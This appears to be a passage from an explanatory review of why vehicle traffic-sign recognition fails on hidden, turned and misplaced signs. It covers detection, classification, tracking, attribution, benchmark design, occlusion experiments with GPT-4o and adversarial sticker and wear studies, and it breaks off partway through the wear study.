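# Why camera-based recognition fails on hidden, tilted and misplaced street signs

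## How a vehicle camera reads a street sign

Traffic sign recognition is a driver-assistance technology in which a camera films the road and trained software finds the signs in the images, identifies them and passes the result to the driver or the car's controls. Carmakers began selling it in 2008, at first only for round speed-limit signs. European law now requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which determines the speed limit from a camera, a map or both and then warns the driver or limits the speed.

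On clean, centred pictures of signs, the best software has been more accurate than people since 2012. In the street, a branch may grow across a sign, a lorry may knock it round on its post, or a road crew may leave it behind where it gives the wrong message. Recognition can fail in each of these cases, but at different points, which this section shows by following a single sign from the camera to the dashboard.

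### One sign, step by step

The camera sits behind the windscreen, typically near the inside mirror, as Menon (2026) describes in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*. It delivers a stream of still images. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) filmed German roads at 25 images a second for *Man vs. Computer*, a comparison of people and software at reading signs. At that rate, a car travelling at 80 km/h towards a round 60 km/h sign on the verge moves about 90 centimetres between images. The sign is small in all but the last few. *Traffic-Sign Detection and Classification in the Wild* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2016) gives a typical sign size of 80 by 80 pixels in an image of 2,000 by 2,000, or about 0.2% of the picture.

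The recogniser (the trained software that finds a sign in an image and names it) first has to find those few pixels, a step called detection. It outputs a box, which is a rectangle around the sign, and a score for how strongly the contents resemble a sign. Older detectors slide a small window over the image at several sizes and test each position. Many newer ones are neural networks (programs that learn from labelled examples) that process the whole image once and predict boxes from the result. Both kinds rely on features that signs share, mainly outline and border colour, so a detector can find red-rimmed circles without using the number inside.

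Classification is the step that tells 60 from 80. The software cuts out the box, scales it to a fixed size and feeds it to a second network, or to a second branch of the same one, which computes a raw score z for every sign class on its list. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the raw scores into shares that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the list has only three classes, with raw scores of 4 for "60", 2 for "80" and 1 for "50". The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the shares are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The answer is "60" with a confidence of 0.84, but this score need not match how often the recogniser is right. The shares add up to one whatever the picture shows, so a pizza advertisement in the box would also get some mixture of speed limits. Ertler, Mislej and colleagues (2019), in *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, addressed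 this by adding a class for other signs and a separate output for background, though a network still has to learn both from examples.

By now the car has moved on and a new image has arrived. Tracking links the box in this image to the box in the last one, so the software can treat them as one sign and combine the readings. If it reads "60" nine times and "80" once, it settles on 60. *A Survey of the Inadequacies in Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* (Magnussen, Le and colleagues) also describes tracking as a partial remedy for hidden signs, because an edge hidden by a branch in one image may be visible a few metres later. The edge may stay hidden if the branch hangs right in front of the sign.

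The software now has a well-supported "60" but must still decide whether the sign applies to this vehicle, lane, direction and time. This decision, called attribution, often can't be made from the pixels inside the box alone. A 60 at the mouth of an exit lane looks the same as a 60 for the main carriageway, so the software needs to know where the sign is relative to the lanes and which lane the car is in. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how vehicles sense the fixed parts of the road, lists signs among the elements that depend most on this lane-level association and mentions lane context and stored maps as aids.

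A car can also get the speed limit from a map, using its satellite position to look up the limit stored for that stretch of road. If the camera and map disagree, the manufacturer needs a rule for which one to use. Relying on the map means missing a sign that a crew put up recently, while relying on the camera means accepting its mistakes.

In the last step, the car displays the sign as a symbol on the instrument cluster, central screen or head-up display. A car with intelligent speed assistance (ISA) may also warn the driver or limit its speed. Track trials of sign recognition systems sold in cars test all the steps together, while most research benchmarks test only one or two.

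### Misses, misreadings and misattributions

A miss occurs when a sign is present but the recogniser doesn't report it. Most misses come from detection, but a classifier can also reject a correctly placed box as background, and a tracker can drop a sign that appears in too few images.

A misreading is a report of the wrong sign, such as 80 for 60, and it comes from classification. The reported sign tends to be of the same type as the real one. In tests by Stallkamp and colleagues, most methods confused speed limits with other speed limits and warning triangles with other triangles, getting the shape right but the number or icon wrong.

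In a misattribution, the recogniser reads the sign correctly, but the system applies it to a vehicle the sign isn't meant for. This error occurs in the attribution stage and can't be detected from the confidence score, which measures only how well the picture fits a class such as "60".

A camera can also report a sign where none exists. Magnussen and colleagues cite a camera that mistook a sticker on the back of a van for a speed-limit sign. Such false reports are detection errors, and they are why researchers need two numbers to score a detector.

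### Precision, recall and box overlap

Suppose a test street has ten signs and a detector returns nine boxes. Eight boxes mark real signs and the ninth marks a round red shop logo. Precision, the share of reported signs that are real, is 8/9, or 89%. Recall, the share of real signs that the detector reports, is 8/10, or 80%.

The usual test of whether a reported box lies on a sign is its overlap with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose both boxes measure 40 by 40 pixels and the reported one sits 12 pixels too far to the right. They share 28 × 40 = 1,120 pixels and together cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,120 = 2,080, so the overlap is 0.54. Ertler and colleagues accept anything above 0.5, so they would count this box as a hit. Houben, Stallkamp and colleagues (2013), in *Detection of Traffic Signs in Real-World Images*, set the threshold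 at 0.6. Under their rule the same box fails, which leaves the detector with seven hits and lowers precision to 78% and recall to 70%. This difference in thresholds is enough to make scores from different benchmarks hard to compare.

Detectors discard boxes below a chosen confidence threshold. Raising the threshold may remove a shop logo mistaken for a sign, but it may also remove a faint real sign, so precision tends to rise as recall falls. Researchers therefore vary the threshold, plot precision against recall and report the area under the curve, called average precision. The mean over all sign classes is abbreviated mAP. These measures don't test attribution, which is whether a sign applies to the road the car is on, so detecting a 60 sign on the exit lane counts as a hit even if the camera car is on the main carriageway.

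### Three faults in the street

Occlusion occurs when something on a sign, or between it and the camera, covers part or all of it. An overgrown hedge is a common cause. If the leaves hide the sign's rim, the detector will probably miss the sign. If a smaller patch hides only the first digit and leaves the rim intact, the detector still finds the sign, but the classifier has to choose between 50, 60 and 80 from the zero alone. Magnussen and colleagues point out that the image may then not contain enough information to determine the limit.

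Rotation comes in two forms. A turned sign has rotated about its post, so that the camera sees its face obliquely; a loose clamp and a windy winter are enough. The circle becomes an ellipse and the digits narrow with it. Detection meets this problem first, because the outline is what it searches for. A tilted sign has rotated in its own plane, for instance on a post that a van has backed into. A tilted circle is still a circle, but its digits slope, and so the first stage at risk is classification. (Triangles and diamonds are less lucky, since tilting changes their outline as well.)

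A placement error is a sign that someone has put up, left or moved to a position that wrongly indicates whom it addresses. A 30 sign for a service road may face the traffic on the main road beside it, or a crew may finish its roadworks and leave the temporary limit standing. The image is clear, and detection and classification can both succeed with high confidence, but the error occurs at attribution, so a sharper camera would not help much. A sign that stands too low is a case of occlusion for the camera, because nearby objects hide it, although Magnussen and colleagues discuss it under position.

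### How the benchmarks removed the faults

Researchers measured progress on shared collections of labelled pictures, and how they built those collections determined which sign faults their recognisers encountered. For the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, the clearest example, Stallkamp and colleagues recorded about ten hours of video while driving in daylight and cut out the signs. This produced 51,840 small pictures in 43 classes. Each picture had the sign in the middle, with a margin of about 10% around it.

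A committee of neural networks correctly named 99.46% of the 12,630 test pictures, making about 68 errors. Thirty-two volunteers averaged 98.84%, and the best single reader, whom the researchers picked from eight candidates, reached 99.22%, or about 99 errors. The task was unusual for people, who had to classify cropped and often blurred pictures by clicking buttons, without the context a driver has. A later entry on the leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik, the Bochum institute behind the benchmark, reached 99.71%.

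Cropping the pictures before the contest removed much of the difficulty. A cropped picture needs no detection, because somebody has already found the sign, and it cannot show a placement error, because the road is gone. The selection of signs also reduced the other faults. Stallkamp and colleagues kept a sign only if the camera had caught it in at least 30 images, which at 25 images a second means 1.2 seconds in view. They did this to get equal numbers of pictures per sign, but the rule would exclude a sign that emerges from behind a tree at the last moment. Some partly covered signs stayed in, and the networks misread a few that had graffiti or reflections across the face. Two more errors came from off-centre crops. People read all of these pictures easily.

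The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark followed in 2013 with 900 images of full street scenes containing 1,206 signs. Teams now had to detect the signs, and three of the 18 still scored 100% in at least one category. Houben and colleagues remarked that one might regard classification as solved, given perfect detection. But the test set held only 360 signs across all categories, and a detector that misses one sign in 200 would find all 360 about one time in six. Turned signs were already a known problem, and one of the leading teams searched for boxes of several proportions to catch signs that had rotated slightly about the vertical axis.

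Zhu and colleagues objected in 2016 that the near-perfect German scores did not represent real tasks. In the cropped benchmark, the sign fills most of the picture, and the classifier never has to reject an object that isn't a sign. Their own collection, TT100K, has 100,000 images from the street-view service of the Chinese internet company Tencent, and 10,000 of them contain a total of 30,000 signs. Their detector reached a recall of 94% and an accuracy (in effect, precision) of 84% at an overlap of 0.5. These scores are lower than the German ones but more informative. For classification, however, they ignored every class with fewer than 100 examples, which left 45 classes.

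The Mapillary dataset of 2019 has 52,453 fully labelled images from around the world and 313 sign classes. The best baseline of Ertler and colleagues scored 83.4 mAP. Their annotators marked partly covered signs as such, which was an advance, but had no mark for signs that are turned, tilted or in the wrong place. They also rejected images from unusual viewpoints. Of the 257,543 boxes they drew, 85,122, or a third, are labelled "ambiguous" because the signs were too small, too blurred or too heavily covered to classify. These boxes have no class, so the mAP score excludes them. The annotators reasonably left these signs unclassified, but drivers still pass them and can read some of them from ten metres further on.

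The largest collection of 2026, TS-1M, again consists of cropped pictures. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, built it by merging earlier datasets, including the German, Tencent and Mapillary ones, with other public sources. It contains 1,267,558 samples in 454 classes, and some of the samples are artificially altered copies. The best model in their main comparison was CLIP, which learns to match images with text. It scored 95.33% overall and 93.13% on crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels. A model that had also trained on written descriptions of each sign reached 96.98%. These scores are lower than the German scores of 2012, but they don't indicate a decline, because choosing among 454 classes is harder than choosing among 43.

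In a more telling test, Zhao and colleagues withheld all German pictures from training. The best model then scored 94.97% on the German benchmark. The longer list of classes may explain part of the gap to 99.46%. The other likely cause is distribution shift, a difference between the images a system was trained on and those it processes in use. Here the shift arose between countries whose signs look much alike.

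TS-1M tests only classification and leaves detection, tracking over time and tests of whole systems to future work. It also includes a map-making demonstration that placed 34 signs from a 1.4-kilometre drive on university roads on a three-dimensional map, but this did not measure errors. Attribution remains the least tested stage. In their survey of road perception, Zhao and colleagues find that current benchmarks are limited in testing reasoning about how road elements relate to one another and consistency from one moment to the next, both of which attribution needs.

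## What geometry and training data predict about hidden, turned and misplaced signs

Simple geometry predicts a good deal about how cameras handle covered, turned and misplaced signs, while benchmark scores reveal little. Geometry determines how many pixels a sign fills and for how long, and it explains why a camera can read a sign correctly but connect it with the wrong road. The rest depends on what the recogniser learned from its training images. The calculations below use assumed round values for the camera, the sign and the road.

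### Pixels on the sign

If f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H the height of the sign and Z its distance, the height of the sign in the image is

h = f × H / Z

With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a round sign 0.6 m across is 18 pixels high at 40 m. If the digits fill a third of the face, they are 6 pixels tall, with about one pixel for each stroke. Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, give a size of 10 by 10 pixels for signs at 200 m. The sign in this example would be only 3.6 pixels high at that distance, so their figure implies a sharper camera or a larger sign. Shrinking a picture is an easy way to imitate distance, and *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) uses it to test which symbols stay readable with fewer pixels.

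Turning a sign about its post doesn't change its height in the image but multiplies its width by the cosine of the angle. A 30-degree turn narrows it by only 13%, but a 60-degree turn halves its width, to 9 pixels at 40 m, and an 80-degree turn leaves 3 pixels at that distance.

A slightly turned sign is therefore easy to read, but its angle is hard to measure. Chiş, Loghin and colleagues found in *Traffic Sign Orientation Estimation from Images Using Deep Learning* that turns of up to 5 degrees are mostly imperceptible to people. At 40 m, such a turn narrows the sign by less than a tenth of a pixel. Even the direction of a large turn barely shows at that distance. If a square sign is turned by 60 degrees, one edge is half a metre nearer the camera than the other but appears only a quarter of a pixel taller. At 10 m, the difference is nearly 4 pixels.

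The direction in which a sign is turned matters more as the car comes close, because the camera then views the sign from the side. At a distance of 10 m, a sign standing 3 m to the right of the camera's path is about 55 pixels wide if it is turned 60 degrees towards the road, but about 17 if it is turned 60 degrees away.

Software can in principle undo the distortion, because the image of a flat sign is a perspective transform of its template and four points are enough to determine the transform. *Simultaneous Traffic Sign Detection and Boundary Estimation using Convolutional Neural Network* (Lee and Kim, 2018) used this to recover the outlines of American signs. But straightening a picture adds no detail, so a sign 9 pixels wide still has only 9 columns of information after stretching. The four points must also be accurate. Lee and Kim's outlines were off by less than 3 pixels, which is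 small on a nearby sign but could be a third of the width of a 9-pixel sign.

Tilt costs no pixels at all, so if a recogniser fails on a tilted sign, the explanation has to come from training.

Occlusion is harder to put into a formula. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Traffic Sign Timely Visual Recognizability Evaluation Based on 3D Measurable Point Clouds*, tried to do so for human drivers, using laser scans of roads. They multiply a factor for apparent area by one for occlusion and one for how far the driver has to look aside. The occlusion factor is

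E = exp(−λ × D)

where D is the covered share of the face, with extra weight for patches near the centre, and λ is a constant above 6. With λ at 7 and equal weights for area and position, a patch over 30% of the face gives a factor of 0.12 at the centre and approaches 0.35 towards the edge.

At least for speed limits, this formula is weak because it accounts for how much of the sign is covered but not whether the covered part distinguishes one number from another. An 8 differs from a 6 by one short stroke at the upper right. If that stroke is 3.5 cm wide and 9 cm long, it takes up about 1% of the sign's face. Covering it lowers the factor by at most 8% but can make an 80 look like a 60.

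### Time in view

At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 m each second, so a sign visible from 60 m down to 10 m stays in view for 3.6 seconds, or about 108 frames at 30 frames per second.

| Distance to sign | Height in image | Width if turned 60° | Time left before 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 12 pixels | 6 pixels | 3.6 s |
| 40 m | 18 pixels | 9 pixels | 2.2 s |
| 20 m | 36 pixels | 18 pixels | 0.7 s |
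| 15 m | 48 pixels | 24 pixels | 0.4 s |

(The widths leave out the sideways offset.)

Suppose a sign stands 3 m to the side of the camera's path, and a tall van is parked with its side 1.5 m from that path and its front bumper 7.5 m short of the sign. By similar triangles, the van blocks the camera's view until the car is 15 m from the sign. The car covers the remaining 5 m of usable view in 0.36 seconds, or about 11 frames. These frames are good because the sign is at least 48 pixels high, but a cheap computer may not process all of them.

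Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, drove 26 km with a recogniser on a small in-car computer that made about five full detections a second. At that rate, the van would leave time for about two detections. Their software can show a provisional answer early, but it needs three matching readings among the last five to lock one in. They warn that signs visible only briefly, such as those at exit ramps, may pass before the lock, and they saw this in a small number of frames at high speed.

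A sign's image grows faster as the car approaches, which makes the sign harder to track. At 50 km/h, the image grows by about 3 pixels a second at 60 m and by 100 at 10 m. A tracker that assumes steady motion will therefore search for the sign in the wrong place just when the picture is best. On a set of difficult drives, Lazar and colleagues found that two standard trackers lowered recall from 0.73 for the detector alone to 0.68 and 0.69. Their own tracker, which also models acceleration and changes in acceleration, reached 0.74.

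### Independent and shared errors

If the recogniser has an even chance of missing the sign in each frame, and the misses are independent, it will miss the sign in all 11 frames only once in 2,048 passes. With 108 frames, this would practically never happen.

A leaf that covers the same digit in every frame breaks the assumption of independence. Let c be the share of passes on which something defeats every frame, q the chance of a miss in any frame on the other passes, and n the number of frames. The chance of missing the sign altogether is

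P = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

With c at 5% and q at 50%, P is 5.05% after 11 frames and 5.00% after 108, so the extra 97 frames barely help. Misreadings can be worse than misses because frames with the same hidden stroke tend to give the same wrong number, and that agreement looks like strong evidence.

Whether errors are shared depends largely on how far the obstruction is from the sign. For the sign 3 m from the camera's path, a twig 2 m in front appears to slide about 60 cm sideways across the sign, its full width, as the car moves from 60 m to 10 m away. A leaf 10 cm in front slides only 2.5 cm, less than the width of a stroke, and a sticker doesn't move at all.

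In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested majority voting on series of ten pictures from the German benchmark, with effects such as rain, darkness and dirt added by computer. The network misread 7.89% of single pictures, and a majority vote reduced this to 3.69% by the tenth picture. If errors at the single-picture rate had been independent, a ten-picture vote would have been wrong in fewer than one series in 1,000.

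Groß and colleagues attribute the dependence to conditions that stay constant or change slowly. Their experiment partly built this in, since they held most of the added effects fixed throughout each series. That is realistic for dirt on a sign, but it affects the exact size of the shortfall. Multiplying the frames' error probabilities as if they were independent produced highly overconfident estimates. A decision tree that used the image conditions and the degree of agreement between frames worked better. For 65.9% of cases, it estimated the chance of error at 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence.

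Combining frames can also lower accuracy. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, voting and locking together raised accuracy from 64.75% to 75.33%, but adding their tracking, voting and filtering rules to a rival detector lowered its accuracy from 72.90% to 66.98%. The tracker dropped some of that detector's fainter detections, and one rule discarded small boxes that looked like advertisements.

### Which road a sign belongs to

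More pixels and more frames improve the reading of a sign but do not settle its attribution, which a bend in the road can upset. Over a distance d, a bend of radius R moves the road sideways by roughly

x = d² / (2R)

On a bend with a radius of 300 m, the road curves 2.7 m away from a straight line over 40 m. Software that assumes the road runs straight ahead misjudges a sign's sideways distance from the car's path by that amount. On a right-hand bend, a sign for the car's own road that stands 3 m to the right of the path appears to be 5.7 m to the right. On a left-hand bend, a service-road sign 8 m to the right of the path appears to be only 5.3 m to the right, which is closer than the sign for the car's own road on the right-hand bend.

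At 20 m the shift is only 0.7 m, and the two signs are clearly separate, at 3.7 m and 7.3 m. By then the car is 0.7 seconds from the 10 m mark. Software can do better by following lane markings or using a map, but both introduce their own errors.

The distance to a sign is also uncertain. A sign 18 pixels high in the image may be 0.6 m tall at 40 m or 0.9 m tall at 60 m, and one picture isn't enough to tell which. Mistaking 40 m for 60 m also increases the estimated sideways offset from 5 m to 7.5 m. Lazar and colleagues avoid the problem by adding lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

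The direction a sign faces is another clue. *Navigational Rule Derivation* (2016), which assigns signs to roads for mapping, keeps a sign if it stands within 10 m of the road, or 15 m of a junction, and faces within 80 degrees of the line from an approaching car. Both signs in the bend example pass the distance test. The angle test is equally loose. A side-road sign stands at roughly 90 degrees to the main road, so a small knock that turns it by 15 degrees could bring it within the limit.

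A tighter limit would need accurate angles, which are hard to get from photographs. Chiş and colleagues' best model was off by 10.34 degrees on average. Another of their models, whose only options were left, right and centre, was correct for 62% of 164 test pictures. Chiş and colleagues say that people often can't tell which road a sign is meant for either.

Researchers increasingly treat attribution as a separate task. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how OpenLane-V2, a public dataset of road scenes, represents it as a table with a row for each lane and a column for each sign or traffic light. An entry is 1 if the sign or light governs the lane and 0 if it does not, so five lanes and four signs require 20 decisions. *Reusing Attention for One-stage Lane Topology Understanding* (2025) includes a comparison in which the best model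 scored 49.4 for finding signs and lights and 28.2 for linking them to lanes. The two scores use different measures, and the second also falls when the model misplaces a lane, so the gap is only rough evidence that linking is harder.

Lazar and colleagues decide whether a sign is relevant after detecting it. They discard signs outside the drivable area on a map, signs more than 100 m away and signs seen from behind. A classifier then judges whether the content of the remaining signs applies to the car's path. This should remove many signs on neighbouring roads. It helps much less with a temporary 30 km/h sign that a crew forgot to remove, because that sign stands beside the right road, faces the right way and gives a plausible limit. The image may not show that the roadworks have ended.

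### Pictures missing from the training set

The standard guarantees of learning theory apply only to new pictures that come from the same distribution as the training pictures. When the distribution shifts, the recogniser may still do well, but its test score is no longer evidence that it will.

A high overall score can also hide poor performance on rare faulty signs. Suppose a recogniser misreads 0.5% of clean signs and half of all faulty ones, and that 1% of the test pictures show faulty signs. Its overall error is 0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 1%, so it scores about 99% despite misreading half of the faulty signs.

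The German benchmark's 30-image rule shows how selection produces such gaps. In the raw video, Stallkamp and colleagues had between about 5 and 250 pictures of each sign. The sign behind the van would have given them only 9, too few to meet the rule. Ertler and colleagues asked their annotators to add missing boxes only for signs more than 10 pixels on the shorter side. At 40 m, the assumed sign is well above that limit when it faces the camera but falls below it when turned by 60 degrees.

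Mishra and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of frame selection on test scores. They tested three recognisers on a set of night-time pictures from India, then on the videos from which those pictures had been chosen. The camera and routes were the same, but the videos included frames with severe glare or blur that were missing from the picture set. Mean average precision was 20 to 30 points lower on the videos, in one case falling from 94.46% to 65.73%.

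Differences between places have a similar effect. Lazar and colleagues trained a detector on data from 14 European countries and tested it on their own recordings from more than 60 countries, made with the same sensor setup. Average precision dropped from 0.55 to 0.38. Further training on the new data raised it to 0.65, above the original score, so the new pictures were not simply harder.

That recovery suggests that more data will solve the problem, but only if the data include the missing cases. Many developers add artificially distorted copies of their training pictures. Tabernik and Skočaj (2019), in *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition*, drew the rotation angles of such copies from a bell curve fitted to the real training signs, which makes the copies realistic but also keeps steep angles rare.

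How rare large angles are depends on the spread of the curve. *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) uses sets of 41,000 artificial training pictures with known spreads. In the medium-variation set, the turn angle has a standard deviation of 13.3 degrees. A turn beyond 60 degrees should then occur about once in 150,000 pictures, so the set probably contains none. In the high-variation set, the standard deviation is 26.6 degrees, and about one picture in 40 should show a sign turned that far. Large tilts are rarer still. The standard deviation for tilt is only 3 degrees even in the high-variation set, so that set is unlikely to include a sign leaning by 15 degrees.

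Developers could easily add more tilt to the training data by rotating pictures, but rotation can change the meaning of some signs. On a blue disc, an arrow pointing up means "ahead only", but after a quarter turn on a loose fixing, the same disc means that drivers must turn. Sielemann and colleagues similarly left mirrored copies out of their training because some signs are mirror images of others.

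### Shortcuts through strokes and scenery

A recogniser can learn a shortcut, a feature that gives the right answer in training but is only part of what identifies the sign, or no part of it, because training rewards any feature that separates the classes. The upper right stroke of the first digit is enough to tell 60 from 80, and nothing in ordinary training forces the network to check the rest. If the network relies on that stroke, a leaf covering it will impair recognition far more than a larger leaf elsewhere on the sign. This is a prediction about trained networks, not a mathematical necessity, and experiments with covered signs can test it.

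Models can also use the background as a shortcut. In tests on general photographs, *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that a normally trained model needed the background to classify 35% of the images correctly. More accurate models could use the background but were less affected when it changed, so reliance on context need not grow with accuracy.

The effect appears to be small for traffic signs. Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on artificial pictures in which each sign stood in its usual setting, such as a wildlife warning among trees. They then tested the networks on signs in usual and random settings. One network scored 99.88% in usual settings and 99.80% in random ones. That is 8 more errors in 10,000 pictures, although it raises the error rate by two-thirds. The pattern held in nearly all their comparisons.

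They also dispute the common assumption that attention to the background is a sign of bad training. Networks trained to tell several sign shapes apart gave more weight to the background than networks trained on a single shape, presumably because an outline is visible only against what lies behind it. Mishra and colleagues enlarge each box by 20% on every side so that the classifier's input includes some of the sign's surroundings.

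Context could help with a covered sign, since a speed limit of 30 is more likely than 120 on a village street. Relying on context could hurt when a crew leaves a sign somewhere unusual. Context also proved misleading in Chiş and colleagues' work on sign angles, where a power cable behind a sign made it seem to face the camera when it had turned to the left. Removing the backgrounds raised the accuracy of their best model from 56% to 62% but lowered the accuracy of others, and the gain amounts to only about ten of the 164 test pictures.

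### High confidence on unfamiliar pictures

A classifier's softmax shares always add up to one, so it has to divide them among the sign classes it was trained on even when a leaf hides the first digit of a speed limit. If 50, 60 and 80 are the only candidates and equally common, an ideal recogniser would give each a share of one third. A real one learns to do this only if its training includes such pictures with suitable labels. The signs without a class in the Mapillary dataset don't provide such examples.

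The softmax formula can make the problem worse by inflating confidence. If an unusual picture doubles the raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier example, confidence in the leading class rises from 0.84 to 0.98, although the order of the classes is the same and the evidence may be no better. In many common networks, raw scores keep growing in proportion as the input moves far beyond the training range, so confidence can approach 1 on the inputs least like the training data. It is debatable how much this matters on the road, since pixel values have fixed limits and a dirty or turned sign is still fairly close to a normal one.

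Mishra and colleagues tested their classifier, which had 41 sign classes, on a video containing signs outside those classes as well as known signs in unusual designs. Accuracy was 37.05%, compared with 75.33% in dense city traffic, while detection fell much less, from 73.12 to 59.44 mAP. They describe the main failure as high-confidence misclassification of unknown signs. Part of the drop in accuracy was unavoidable, because the classifier could not correctly label a sign whose class was not among the 41.

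A recognition system could withhold an answer. Mishra and colleagues suggest methods that measure how far an image is from the known classes. Lazar and colleagues train a separate classifier to label each sign as readable, unreadable or seen from behind, and another to estimate, in steps of 25%, how much of the sign is covered. Either approach might stop the system from guessing at a half-hidden number, but neither would catch a clean sign in the wrong place.

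## Laboratory experiments with covered signs

In a laboratory, researchers can cover part of a sign and keep the rest of the picture the same, so any change in the answer comes from the cover. Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, did this with 30 British signs and GPT-4o, a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and can describe an image in words. They made versions of each sign with 100, 80, 70, 50, 30, 20 and 10% of it visible. The cover was either an opaque rectangle in a random position or a rectangle rising from the bottom edge, as if a vehicle stood in front. Four set-ups of the model described each of the 390 pictures three times, giving 4,680 answers.

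GPT-4o also graded the answers. Two of the researchers had written a short description of each sign. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 10 against that description and separately judged, by a strict standard, whether the two meant the same thing. The shares below are calculated from the published counts and combine both kinds of cover and all four set-ups.

| Part of sign visible | Answers scoring above 7 | Scoring above 7 and a strict match |
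|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 47% |
| 80% | 44% | 30% |
| 70% | 39% | 28% |
| 50% | 28% | 21% |
| 30% | 8% | 3% |
| 20% | 9% | 4% |
| 10% | 5% | 2% |

The model gave good answers for only 60% of the uncovered signs, so many of its failures were not caused by the cover. It gave about half as many good answers with half the sign visible as with the whole sign, and about an eighth as many with 30% visible. The sharpest drop was between 50% and 30% visibility.

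### Gradual averages and sudden failures

That fall does not show whether models fail gradually or suddenly. Counting answers above a cut-off of 7 can make a gradual decline look sudden, and Noe and colleagues found that the average score declined smoothly when the cover rose from below. But averaging over 30 signs can also make sudden failures look gradual. If each sign became unreadable as soon as its key symbol was covered, and the symbols sat at different heights, the average would still decline gradually. One test sign has its hours, "8–20", in the upper part, where they stay visible until only about 30% of the sign is left. A model could read this sign well through most of the range and then lose the hours within a single step.

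Random rectangles reduced recognition more between full and half visibility than they did after that, probably because they often cover the centre of the picture, where many signs carry their symbol. A square block that lies wholly inside a square picture and covers 20% of it hides the centre point in 65% of random positions. From 25% upwards, it is too large to fit anywhere without hiding the centre. A block rising from below reaches the centre only when it covers 50% of the picture.

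High scores were also least reliable when little of the sign was visible. At full visibility, the strict judge rejected 22% of the answers that had scored above 7. With 30% or less visible, it rejected 54 to 63% of such answers. The model was apparently producing descriptions that sounded right but missed the rule. The judge was harsh, though, and in a sample of 49 answers it rejected 17 that one of the researchers had accepted as matches. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well read more from the same fragments, but they still can't read a digit that isn't in the picture.

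### Which parts carry the meaning

The geometry of speed-limit signs suggests that a small cover over a stroke that distinguishes one number from another does more harm than a larger cover elsewhere. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*, using 11 image networks trained on the German benchmark. The networks are now outdated, but the experiment's design is still useful because it separates the effect of the amount of cover from the effect of its position.

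The team first put ordinary-looking stickers at random on pictures of five kinds of sign, using up to five stickers or covering about 20% of the face. Accuracy hardly changed. They then used a program to search for harmful positions. It tried every sticker in a pool at 100 random places, kept the sticker and position that increased the network's error most, and repeated the process for the next sticker. The team then put the resulting stickers on real signs and filmed them with a phone on a dashboard while driving towards them from 50 m away. For comparison, they also tried an adversarial patch, a conspicuous pattern that other researchers had designed to confuse networks.

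| Sign | Correct, clean | Correct, stickers in searched positions | Correct, adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 97.85% | 0.71% | 100% |
| Yield | 100% | 2.59% | 99.37% |
| Stop | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No entry | 99.64% | 5.15% | 100% |
| Children crossing | 100% | 0.7% | 99.37% |

(Each figure is an average over only two or three networks.)

The stickers covered 18% of the face on average and the patch 24%, yet the patch barely reduced accuracy because it left the important features visible. On the 30 km/h sign, only the 3 distinguishes it from the 20 and 80 signs, and the search concentrated on that digit. "20% covered" is therefore a poor description of a test, because roughly that much cover can leave accuracy almost unchanged or reduce it to nearly zero.

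Bayzidi and colleagues attribute the stop sign's strength to its word and its octagonal outline, which no other sign in the German set shares. The outline can't be the whole explanation, because the yield sign is the only triangle in that set that points down, and it still failed. Redundancy probably matters too, since a sticker over one letter of STOP leaves three others.

Different networks relied on much the same parts of a sign. Stickers placed to mislead ResNet-18, the smallest network of its family, reduced average accuracy across all 11 networks to 30%. Replacing one network with another from the same period would have helped only somewhat.

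Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7*, pasted snow-like patches onto a stop sign and ran YOLOv7, a detector that has since been superseded. Confidence declined as the snow spread. When the snow hid the upper edge of the octagon, the detector failed to detect the sign, even though little of the face was covered. The same amount of snow at the bottom did not have this effect.

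The detector relied much less on the lettering. It reported a stop sign with more than 80% confidence both when the octagon carried the letters KFC and when the sign was green. This is compatible with the sticker study's results, because that study tested classification, not detection. But YOLOv7 had learned only four classes in this experiment (stop signs, speed limits, crossings and traffic lights), so an octagon was enough to identify a stop sign. The ordinary test set contained only nine stop signs, and the snow results are curves for individual pictures, without error rates.

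### Ordinary wear and damage chosen to mislead

Rust, peeling paint and dirt can also remove parts of a sign. Imaging and Machine Vision Europe's *Worn traffic signs pose risks for vision-based driving systems* presented a study from SeoulTech, a university in Seoul, as evidence that natural wear could fool AI vision. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the paper it reported on, contains two very different results, and the headline fits one better than the other.

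The researchers trained an image generator on 2,272 pictures of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones, until it could add realistic damage to a clean sign. A program then searched for damage that would make a classifier misread the sign. It tried up to 450 variants per sign, in up to 15 rounds of 30. After each round it kept the most harmful variant and increased the strength of the changes, and it stopped at the first misreading. On average across eight classifiers, the search succeeded for 91% of the signs in one test set and 93% in another.

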